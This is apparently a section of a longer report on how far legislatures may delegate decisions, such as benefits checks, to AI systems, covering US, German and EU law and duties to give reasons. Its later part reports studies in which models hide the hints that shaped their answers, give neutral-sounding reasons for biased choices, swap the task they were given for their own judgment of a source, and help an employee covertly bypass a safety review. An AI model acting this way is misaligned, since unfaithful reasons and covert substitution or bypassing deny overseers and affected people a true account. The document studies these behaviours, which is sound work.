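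A practical task can contain a dispute that people have overlooked for years. In *Invisible Women* (2019), Caroline Criado Perez describes how the Swedish town of Karlskoga used to clear snow from main roads first and footpaths last. When officials reviewed the town's services for gender equality in 2011, they realized that this order favored commuters who drove, more often men, over people who walked or used public transport, more often women. The town began clearing footpaths first. An AI system told to clear the main roads first could have planned excellent routes every winter without raising the issue. Giving it the task would still have been reasonable, because the town could change the order as soon as somebody noticed the problem.

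## What legislatures must decide before AI may act

Constitutions prevent legislatures from delegating some decisions as freely as Karlskoga could delegate its snow clearing. Courts in the United States, Germany and the European Union have developed rules about which decisions lawmakers must make themselves before anyone else may act. The courts had ministries and agencies in mind, but the rules also affect how much of a benefits agency's formula a legislature could leave to the designers of an AI system.

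### The intelligible principle in American law

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to give that power away. Congress can still let officials decide how to carry out a law, so courts need a way to tell lawful discretion from a transfer of lawmaking power. The Supreme Court set out a test in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had fixed import duties but told the president to adjust them to equalize the costs of producing goods at home and abroad, and President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

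That principle was almost a formula. If a pound of some chemical cost ten cents to make in America and four cents abroad, the duty should be six cents. The president's experts had to find out the costs, but Congress had already decided how to use them to set the duty.

Later courts accepted much vaguer instructions. The Supreme Court did strike down two laws in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of certain oil with no criterion for when to do so, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for all of American industry. But the Court has since upheld laws that told agencies to set "just and reasonable" rates, to regulate in the "public interest", and to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the Court hasn't struck down a statutory delegation under the test in some 90 years.

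The US Supreme Court explained the test again in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress must make clear the general policy an agency has to pursue and the limits of the agency's power, and it must give more guidance when that power is greater. A decision that affects the whole economy requires much more guidance than a decision about which grain elevators count as "country elevators".

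The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies. In early 2022 these came to 25.2 percent of the revenue subject to the charge. A nonprofit called Consumers' Research argued that the contributions were a tax and that Congress therefore had to set a rate or a cap. Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that a law allowing the FCC to collect up to $5 trillion would set a cap but hardly limit the agency, whereas "sufficient" rules out collecting too much as well as too little.

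Numbers in the benefits statute could be equally vague. If Congress let the agency count each needless check as a loss of anywhere between $1 and $1 million, the agency would still decide almost entirely for itself how much weight to give those losses.

The ruling also lets agencies make some trade-offs. The FCC may subsidize only services that are essential, affordable and widely used, but it may have to choose between a larger subsidy for fewer people and a smaller one for more people. The Court accepted that degree of policy judgment. Weighing savings against hardship to honest claimants is a similar trade-off, so Congress could probably leave that to an agency too. The three dissenters would have required firmer limits, at least for taxes.

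### Private advisers and automatic approval

The FCC relies on a private company, called the Administrator, to estimate what the subsidies will cost. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of their industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which coal companies only proposed prices, which a government agency could approve, change or reject. The Court held in 2025 that the Administrator's role is advisory in the same way. The Administrator may not make policy and must ask the FCC when the rules are unclear.

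Consumers' Research objected that the FCC rubber-stamps the estimates. The Court replied that it doesn't matter how often an agency overrules its adviser, as long as the advice can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

Under this reasoning, an agency could easily use a private developer's AI system lawfully. An official could satisfy the rule by approving every recommendation, even if the official were as short of time and training as the personnel officer in Loi and Spielkamp's example. But the Administrator mostly estimates costs under detailed rules, whereas the language model that sorted contracts for the Department of Veterans Affairs had to work out for itself what "directly supporting patient care" meant, the kind of question the Administrator would have had to send back to the FCC.

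### Changes in who fills the gaps

The Supreme Court has left the intelligible-principle test mild but has restricted agencies in other ways. Under the major questions doctrine, which it applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), judges presume that Congress hasn't given an agency power over a matter of great political and economic significance unless the statute clearly grants it. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Justice Kavanaugh, concurring in the FCC case, thought these two developments had substantially reduced the dangers of broad delegation.

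The major questions doctrine matters for AI because most agencies would be using powers that Congress gave them without AI in mind. Suppose an agency relied on an old power to "determine eligibility" to let an AI system decide millions of disability claims. Opponents could argue that this raised a major question and required clear authorization from Congress. Their case would be weaker if the AI only scored claims to determine which ones staff looked at first.

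The third change is that the president can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. In the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the majority thought that protecting officials from the president doesn't lead to a "promised land of technocratic governance" and often just makes them more subservient to Congress. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Justice Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wants stronger nondelegation and major questions doctrines now that these agencies' powers have moved to the president.

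Gorsuch's concern applies to weights and thresholds. If Congress leaves a threshold open, the president can press an agency's leaders to change it and replace them if they refuse. A central AI system could put the change into effect the same day, whereas human caseworkers do so only as thousands of them change their habits.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) interprets these rulings as an attempt to move decisions to institutions that the public can understand and hold responsible. He agrees that accountability has eroded but thinks the Court is sacrificing expertise to restore it. He hopes AI can help courts and Congress understand complicated decisions without forcing agencies to become simpler.

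### Coglianese and Lehr on the objective function

The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, argue that machine learning easily satisfies the nondelegation doctrine. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, which people must specify. If courts accept an instruction as broad as acting in the public interest, they must also accept a goal that is precise and measurable. Coglianese and Lehr expect that if Congress deliberately authorized machine learning, it would understand the need to specify an objective and would state its goals more clearly than usual.

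They also explain why courts shouldn't treat a machine like a private company. An algorithm has no business interests of its own, and officials can change it, reject its results or switch it off. They compare it to a measuring instrument, since officials who use a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish don't delegate any power to the thermometer. Similarly, a federal court let the FCC use a private company's measurements of radio audiences in its ownership rules because the FCC still decided what served the public interest.

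The thermometer comparison works for a system that estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong, but not for one that decides whom to check. That decision depends on how bad a needless check is, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on how much anyone minds spoiled fish. Coglianese and Lehr recognize part of this problem in their footnotes, where they note that an agency can choose the ratio of false positives to false negatives and could bias an algorithm that way. They also suggest that courts might look more closely at a system if only junior staff had chosen its objective function and made "other normative choices".

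A statute might tell the benefits agency to reduce wrong payments without burdening honest claimants, without saying how to weigh the two goals. It would probably pass the intelligible-principle test, since it states a policy and a limit, and courts have accepted less guidance than that. The agency's designers might then write an objective function that counts each needless check as a loss of $50. That formula has the precision Coglianese and Lehr look for, but Congress didn't write it. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can rescue an unlawfully vague delegation by adopting limits of its own. The delegation's validity therefore depends on the statute, not on the designers' formula.

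Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore convincing only where Congress supplies the goal in enough detail. They acknowledge that agencies are more likely to adopt machine learning under existing general powers. For those cases, they relied partly on judges deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes. They warned that this deference could change, and *Loper Bright* has since changed it. Their argument also fits optimizers better than language-model agents, because the developer chose the objective function an agent was trained on, and it needn't have anything to do with benefits.

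Their legal conclusion may still be right, because the test is so easy to pass. American courts ask whether Congress has given an agency enough guidance, and $50 and $150 could both be lawful under the same guidance. A law can therefore pass the test without meeting the first premise of the division of labor, which requires citizens or their representatives to settle an aim's trade-offs.

### When an agency no longer has the expertise

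In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that Americans accept powerful unelected agencies because these are supposed to have expertise and to respond quickly when conditions change. An agency that buys software it doesn't understand, and can't explain or correct the results, gives up both. Even if Congress followed every rule when it delegated the power, its reason for delegating to that agency has disappeared. Calo and Citron want agencies to adopt tools that strengthen their expertise and flexibility, and they don't want to ban the technology.

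The objection is strong against a department that replaces its specialists with a product only the vendor can maintain, but weaker against one that keeps its specialists and gives them a capable model, since they may then know more than before. The objection's strength depends on whether someone in the agency can tell when the system is wrong and has the authority to change it.

Better AI also creates a problem that neither side of this debate fully addresses. Legislatures leave trade-offs to agencies partly because legislators lack the knowledge to make them. If a committee can use a model to see how many honest claimants each threshold would affect, it can no longer cite that lack of knowledge. It might still lack the time, and its members might prefer not to take the blame for a number. But expertise would then justify leaving only the technical work to the agency, not the decision about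 how much weight to give to avoiding needless checks.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies lessons from administrative law to a related question, how far people should let AI help govern AI. Agencies know more than the legislatures that create them and may pursue their own goals, and he thinks AI systems present a similar problem. He recommends delegating only for specific and limited purposes, requiring reasons, involving the public, and not delegating some matters at all. He suggests that humans may need to design or closely supervise critical risk thresholds. An AI could research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it.

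This proposal suits benefit checks, provided the person sees more than one threshold and knows what each would do. Caputo's 2026 article adds that if updating a model amounts to amending the rule it applies, the agency should have to go through a new legal process. Otherwise, an agency could adopt a threshold after long public debate and then change who gets checked by installing the next version of the model.

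### What the German parliament must decide itself

German constitutional law requires more of legislatures. Under the essential-matters principle (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*), parliament must itself decide the most important questions, especially those that affect basic rights. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, also requires any statute that lets the government issue regulations to specify the content, purpose and scope of that power.

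The Federal Constitutional Court applied the principle to nuclear power in 1978, in a case about the Kalkar reactor. The court held that only parliament could decide whether to allow nuclear power. But parliament could require precautions that matched the "state of science and technology" and let the authorities work out what that meant, because figures fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. Political controversy alone doesn't make a matter essential. In 1998 the court let education ministers reform German spelling without a statute, although the reform had caused an uproar.

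A 2017 judgment on medical school admissions is a closer parallel to how an AI system weights criteria. Medicine had far more applicants than places, and universities selected students by school grades and other criteria. The court held that the legislature itself must decide what kinds of criteria count. Universities could work out the details but couldn't add other criteria. By this reasoning, a legislature would have to state what an AI system may consider when it distributes something people have a basic right to compete for, but it wouldn't have to set every weight.

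### The judgment on automated police analysis

The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with automated analysis directly in *Automated data analysis* (2023). Police in the state of Hesse had bought software from the American company Palantir that linked separate databases and could draw on telephone records and data from seized phones. They used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them to prevent possible crimes. Hamburg had passed a similar law but hadn't used it yet.

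The court held that analyzing stored data intrudes on people's right to control their personal information, even if the police collected all of it lawfully, because the analysis can reveal new things about them. How serious the intrusion is depends mainly on which data and methods the police use. A legislature can therefore either reserve far-reaching analysis for cases of identifiable danger to something as important as human life, or allow analysis in more situations if the law tightly limits the data and methods. Hamburg and Hesse had done neither, so the court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, with strict limits on its use in the meantime.

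The court also observed that learning systems can intrude especially deeply, because they may develop their own patterns instead of applying those that police officers already know. Their results can become hard to trace, and the state could lose control of the systems. bidt, a Bavarian research institute, explains that Hesse used only an ordinary algorithm, but its law was loose enough to permit AI, so the court set its standards assuming the police might use it. Hamburg's legislators had changed the word "analysis" to "interpretation", mainly to stress that no self-learning algorithm would evaluate the data, but the court still struck down the law.

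Legislators must set the basic limits on data and methods, but they can let the authorities fill in organizational and technical details. The authorities then have to adopt general criteria in advance, document them reliably and publish them. This would prevent an agency from leaving an important setting in a configuration file that outsiders can't see.

A benefits agency that linked tax, bank and employment records would have to take the judgment into account, though courts might be less strict with it than with covert police work. Further rulings may clarify the limits, since the civil rights group GFF, which supported the successful complaints, has two more pending against data-analysis rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

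### Section 35a and attempts to extend it

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is room to judge whether a vague legal term applies. A computer may calculate a fee from a fixed table, but under this section it may not decide alone whether to waive the fee for someone in hardship. A regulation can give the permission as well as a statute, so parliament doesn't always have to vote on it.

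Section 35a looks like a legal version of the division between facts and values, because it leaves decisions that require judgment to people. But it covers only the decision that reaches the citizen. Designers can build many value judgments into a system that selects claims for checking, and the section doesn't apply to those judgments because selecting a claim isn't yet a legal decision about it. It also doesn't apply if an official makes the final decision, however closely that official follows the system's advice.

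A separate rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, doesn't mention discretion. It permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automatic procedure would miss. Such a rule would have helped an Australian student who explained that a year's income had all come from a summer job.

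German tax law shows how a legislature can regulate a selection system without setting its weights. The Fiscal Code lets tax offices use software to decide which returns need checking, but they must also check some returns at random, have officials examine the flagged ones, let officials select others themselves, and review the system regularly. The Code forbids publishing details that could endanger fair and lawful taxation. This makes the system harder to cheat, but it also prevents voters from finding out how the tax offices weigh missed revenue against needless checks.

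In May 2025, Hesse's Green Party introduced a bill, the *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung (HKIVerwG)*, that would give authorities general permission to automate decisions fully. It would still exclude decisions that involve discretion, unless the authority has a settled practice that binds it to decide similar cases alike. Automation beyond these limits would require a formal act of parliament. Anyone subject to an automated decision could demand, free of charge and within a month, that a person review it. If the demand was admissible, the decision would no longer count as delivered, and only a person could issue a new one.

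The exception for settled practice is sensible where officials already follow a fair routine. But it could turn the officials' value judgments into code without parliament considering them. If the Dutch tax authority had had discretion and had always chosen to recover the full childcare benefit, such a rule could have allowed a computer to continue the practice. The bill's public register would list a system's purpose, data sources and even its energy use, but the bill doesn't require it to list weights or thresholds.

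A committee of the state parliament held a public hearing on the bill in November 2025 (Hessischer Landtag, 2025). In May 2026 the committee recommended that parliament reject the bill at its third reading (Hessischer Landtag, 2026). The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Alternative for Germany outvoted the Greens.

### The Meroni limits and Article 290

The European Union has limited delegation since *Meroni*, a case the Court of Justice decided in 1958. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of today's European Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a fund that kept down the price of scrap metal. The court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if a court could strictly check their use against objective criteria. It couldn't delegate wide discretion, because that would replace its choices with the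 delegate's and so transfer responsibility.

*Meroni* is relevant to AI because the court explained where discretion comes from. The treaty's objectives could conflict, and the court held that reconciling them required real discretion and difficult choices. Reducing wrong payments without burdening honest claimants requires the same kind of reconciliation. If an EU institution told an outside body to do this without saying how to balance the two goals, the body would seem to have the kind of discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

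Later judgments have allowed more delegation. In 2014 the court allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall, because EU law set detailed conditions that courts could check. In 2024 it held that a specialized EU board's plan for winding up a failing bank had legal effect only because the Commission had endorsed it. Like the American ruling on the FCC's Administrator, the 2024 judgment lets a specialized body prepare a difficult decision if a responsible institution adopts it.

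Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a legislative act to give the Commission power to supplement or amend the act's "non-essential elements". The act must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. Essential elements are reserved for the legislature, normally the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. In a 2012 case on guarding sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that a matter is essential if it requires political choices that weigh conflicting interests. It added that powers that seriously interfere with fundamental rights may also need the legislature's involvement.

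This test comes closer than the American one to showing whether designers are making policy, because it covers whether a decision involves a political weighing of interests, not just whether there is guidance. But EU courts defer to experts in other areas, as the Court of Justice did over the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The rules also apply only to what EU institutions delegate, not to how a member state runs its own benefits agency.

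### The benefits agency under each approach

The table shows who would probably have to make each choice in the benefits example. The European column imagines an agency of the EU.

| Choice | United States | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing wrong payments and sparing honest claimants | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
| Which records the system may combine | Agency, within privacy laws | Legislature sets the limits | Legislature, if the intrusion is serious |
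| Weight on a needless check | Agency | Legislature sets the criteria, agency the figure | Legislature, or agency within narrow limits |
| Score that triggers a letter | Agency | Agency, under published rules | Agency, under criteria a court can check |
| Score that stops payments | Agency, with a fair procedure | Legislature sets the conditions | Legislature sets the conditions |

The weight on a needless check is the hardest entry to predict for Germany. The judgment on medical schools is a better guide than the Kalkar judgment, and it would let parliament name the considerations and leave the exact figure to the agency. An agency could cite Kalkar to argue that technical settings have to change with experience, but that judgment let the authorities follow scientific progress, which can't settle this weight. Parliament itself would still have to say when an agency may stop payments that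 someone needs to live on, because Germans have a constitutional right to a minimum standard of living.

None of the three approaches clearly requires a legislature to vote on a number such as $50 or $150. A legislature could set a range, which would respect its authority and leave the agency some flexibility, but even a range that looks narrow can give the agency a lot of discretion. Suppose a statute lets the agency value a needless check at anything from $100 to $200, and the average overpayment is $1,000. By the threshold formula, the agency should check claims that are more than 9 percent likely to be wrong if it chooses $100, and more than 17 percent likely if it chooses $200.

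Among the 10,000 claimants in the earlier table, 8,000 each had a 10 percent chance of having made a wrong claim. At $100, the agency would check all 10,000, including 8,300 honest claimants. At $200, it would check 2,000, including 1,100 honest ones. Legislators who saw these figures before voting could choose a narrower range, or keep the range but forbid the agency from checking more than 1,500 honest claimants for every 10,000 people it scores.

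## The duty to give reasons as a check on means chosen by AI

Many legal systems impose a *reason-giving duty*, a legal obligation on authorities to explain their decisions. The duty can cover choices that no legislator foresaw, including many that the designers of an AI system make. For example, suppose a statute lets a benefits agency count a needless check as costing anywhere from $100 to $200. Legislators have no say in which figure the agency picks, but a court or a claimant may still be able to demand the agency's reasons.

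### What reasons are for

Having to write down reasons can improve a decision. A caseworker who tries to explain why a hospital stay doesn't excuse a late form may find the explanation unconvincing and accept the form. Reasons also show people what to challenge. A student who received a Robodebt letter couldn't object to income averaging without knowing that the department used it.

An authority that gives reasons also treats people as entitled to an answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research showing that people accept even unfavorable decisions more readily when authorities explain them in a way that signals neutrality and respect. Abiri concludes that even an accurate system will seem arbitrary if nobody can tell why it acted.

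With AI, an agency can get one of these benefits without the others. A language model can write a courteous letter at almost no cost, and a claimant may feel respected by it even if it had no influence on the decision and contains nothing to challenge. Requiring a model to give reasons before it decides may not improve its decisions either. In an affordable-housing experiment, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that models changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices when asked for a rationale first, and that the direction of the change depended on the model.

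Reasons for a general rule differ from reasons for a decision about one person. A claimant who learns only that their score was 0.3 can dispute the data behind the score, but not the threshold, which the agency set for everyone. A public debate about the threshold won't reveal that the agency has confused this claimant with someone of the same name.

An explanation of how a model works also differs from a justification of what the agency did. For example, "Your score was high because your earnings vary from month to month" explains a score, while "The law lets us ask for payslips when reported earnings differ from tax records, and yours differ by $400" justifies a request for payslips. The Dutch tax authority could have truthfully explained that its model took account of parents' nationality, but this would not have justified its actions, because the use of nationality was one of the things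 wrong with the model. A sound justification written after the decision may also fail to explain how the decision was made. Duties to give reasons mainly require justifications, but courts may need an explanation as well to find out whether a justification is genuine.

### How American courts review general rules

American courts usually ask whether an agency reasoned properly rather than whether it made the best choice, and they hold it to the reasons it gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had prevented a company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganization, because it believed that earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court disagreed about those decisions and refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission hadn't relied on. The Commission then reached the same result, this time citing its own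 experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

Under *Chenery*, an agency that adopted an optimizer's recommendation would have to record its reasons when it acted. It couldn't wait for a lawsuit and then have a language model write the best available defense. But as the second ruling shows, an agency that loses can sometimes keep its policy by finding better reasons for it.

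Courts also check whether an agency ignored an obvious alternative. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers had planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach, and the agency doubted these would do much good. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that dropping the rule was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts it found to the choice it made.

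An optimizer can compare far more options than any agency, but only those its designers include. Suppose it compares a million thresholds for stopping payments and picks the best one, but nobody has given it the option of phoning claimants first. The agency would be open to the same objection as in *State Farm*.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) dealt with a false reason. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question soon after taking office and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed the question and that the evidence could support asking it, but a majority of five justices found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision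 back.

The judges in that case learned about Ross's motives mainly from emails and memos. An agency that wanted to cut benefits could choose an objective function that did so and describe it as a way to reduce errors. If its staff had not discussed their purpose in writing, the objective function would be the best evidence of that purpose, and a court would need to see it. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what statutes mean but left this review of their reasoning in place.

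People can't respond to an agency's reasons if they don't know it is changing a rule. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a person with disabilities would receive under a Medicaid program. The state replaced their judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and some people lost much of their care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the department had probably failed to give proper public notice of the change. The court treated adopting an algorithm as making a rule, which supports the critics' view that choosing means can be policy-making. But it didn't decide how many hours anyone needed, and the state could still propose the same method again with proper notice.

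### Reasons for a decision about one person

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials who end someone's welfare payments must state their reasons and the evidence they relied on. European courts have since considered what an authority owes people when software makes or shapes the decision.

In 2015 Italy began a large recruitment of teachers and used an algorithm to assign them to schools. Some received posts far from home while lower-ranked colleagues did better, and the teachers couldn't find out why. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2019 that an authority must let people learn, in language they can understand, who designed such an algorithm, how it reaches decisions, which data it uses and what priorities it follows. In December 2019 the court added that authorities may also use algorithms for discretionary decisions,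 but that a person must be able to check and overrule the result. It also held that software companies can't rely on confidentiality to keep the method secret from the people it affects.

The Italian duty to disclose priorities would help a claimant learn how an agency weighs savings against needless checks. The duty is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because the agent may have no written priorities.

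In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council allowed authorities to make some individual decisions entirely by algorithm, on the condition that they can explain to the person concerned, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case. Authorities therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. An agency could still train a machine learning model, examine it and put a fixed version into use, as long as it could explain the results. A tax system that continually experimented on taxpayers, like the one Mökander and Schroeder imagined, would have much more trouble meeting the condition.

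The EU's Court of Justice clarified what a useful explanation contains in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment suggested that she couldn't pay. EU data protection law gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company that assessed her credit must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides what the customer may see.

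Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* says the right covers decisions that an organization bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right covers decisions made "on the basis of" AI output, an agency can't avoid it merely by having an official sign each one. The right might not cover a claimant whom a system only selected for a routine check.

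Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, but it may take longer to have much effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so people already have a right that depends on classification rules that don't yet apply. The European Union also exempted systems already in use before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. An agency with an older system might therefore argue that it owes no explanation until 2030.

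*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organization BEUC, calls for guidelines that would make explanations "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms". Even a correct explanation may not be actionable. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family who apply for American public housing with too many assets and a home they could live in, either of which disqualifies them. A language model correctly tells them that their assets exceed the limit. If they reduce their assets and apply again, the agency will refuse them because of the home.

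Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain why applications were refused under seven sets of rules, including those for food aid and student aid. When a refusal had several grounds, 37 percent of the explanations that fully stated a true reason still left out something the applicant needed to fix, so a second application would have been refused too. The five most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, mentioned enough for a second application to succeed in 92 to 99 percent of cases. Nearly all the weaker models did better when asked for every applicable rule. Arunkumar V recommends deriving explanations from the decision rules themselves and checking whether acting on them works.

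### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

In the housing example, fixed rules made the decision and the language model only described it, so anyone could compare the description with the rules. When a language model makes the decision itself, there may be no rules to compare its explanation with. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns that a model may produce a plausible rationale without having identified what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes that a model's written reasoning is faithful only if its steps affect the conclusion. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step wasn't one of the model's reasons.

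In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of AI models discloses what influenced their answers, in an experiment that *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning trained a model to exploit hints for rewards, its reasoning disclosed this less than 2 percent of the time.

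Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. DeepSeek-R1 was again included. The models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers at rates ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. The second figure matters more for a duty to give reasons, because a claimant would normally see only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain, since three methods of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

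Hints are an artificial test, and the reasons models give may be more accurate in ordinary cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, but can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer. Many benefit claims are easy for a current model, so the reasons it writes for those decisions may be performative.

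Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make the best argument for trusting stated reasons. They asked 18 models to judge cases from medicine, business and ethics and to explain each judgment. Other models then predicted how each model would judge a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons.

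But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. If an agency's system cited a neutral principle but in fact treated men and women differently, each of its letters could look reasonable, and somebody would have to compare cases to notice the difference.

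A model can also replace the aim it was given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined tasks in which models had to stay faithful to a source whose content they might object to. The Claude model argued in 65 percent of its reasoning texts that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. This reasoning looks responsible, and a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction can't tell that the model has substituted a different task. A court reviewing an AI system's decision would therefore need the agency's instructions as well as the model's reasons. The models in this study are no longer current, but a court would still need to compare the two even if newer models strayed less often.

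### Officials who rationalize

Human officials also give reasons that aren't their real ones, sometimes without knowing it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favored the pair on the right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when asked. Caputo uses this work to argue that nobody can verify why a claims examiner refused a disability application, perhaps not even the examiner. In his view, officials also learn to write documents that will survive a court's review, whatever their actual reasoning.

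It would be unfair to reject AI because its stated reasons are sometimes false, since officials' stated reasons are sometimes false too. The available studies don't compare models and officials on the same decisions, so they don't show which is worse. But a model's reasons are much easier to test, because an agency can run the same case again with one fact changed, whereas an official would remember the first version.

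Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). One model, asked to explain some code, misdescribed what a function did in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers replaced the misleading names "max" and "min" in the code with "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. In another case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because it had been instructed to be "direct, honest, and bold". An investigation typically cost a dollar or two. Three interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, did not help predict the results of such experiments, so for now an agency may learn more by changing the input than by looking inside the model.

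An agency could test the reasons in its refusal letters. If the stated reason for refusing a claim is a missing payslip, the agency can add a payslip to a copy of the file and see whether the system still refuses. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applied this kind of test to small open models that chose among candidates and stated what a rejected one lacked. In the clearest result about the content of these reasons, supplying the missing fact changed a model's choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. Other versions of the experiment gave mixed results. About 32 percent of the specific complaints were wrong because the candidate's profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An agency could catch such errors by checking each letter against the file before sending it.

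When decisions are too numerous or too complex to explain one by one, Abiri suggests publishing stable principles that state what a system tries to do and what it will not do. People would also get short letters when the consequences are serious, and a way to have someone review the decision. Outsiders can compare published principles with thousands of results, but a claimant can't learn from them whether the system applied them correctly in his or her case.

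### Caputo's dossier and deference to audits

Caputo doubts that courts should rely mainly on an agency's explanations of what its AI did, because such explanations would invite rationalization and show only that the agency "can tell a good story". He proposes that agencies compile a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system they rely on to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, how much it influences decisions, whether staff ever overrule it, where its data came from, how it performed for different groups, how it failed under testing, and how the agency monitors it. It would also name the officials responsible and list every change to the system. The dossier would become part of the record that courts review, and more important systems would need more documentation.

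If an update significantly changed who gets benefits or which facts matter, the agency would have to revise the dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effects. Caputo would look at results for different groups as well as overall approval rates. A new model might approve as many disability claims as the old one but give more weight to medical evidence and less to work history. Claimants would need to know that when deciding what to submit.

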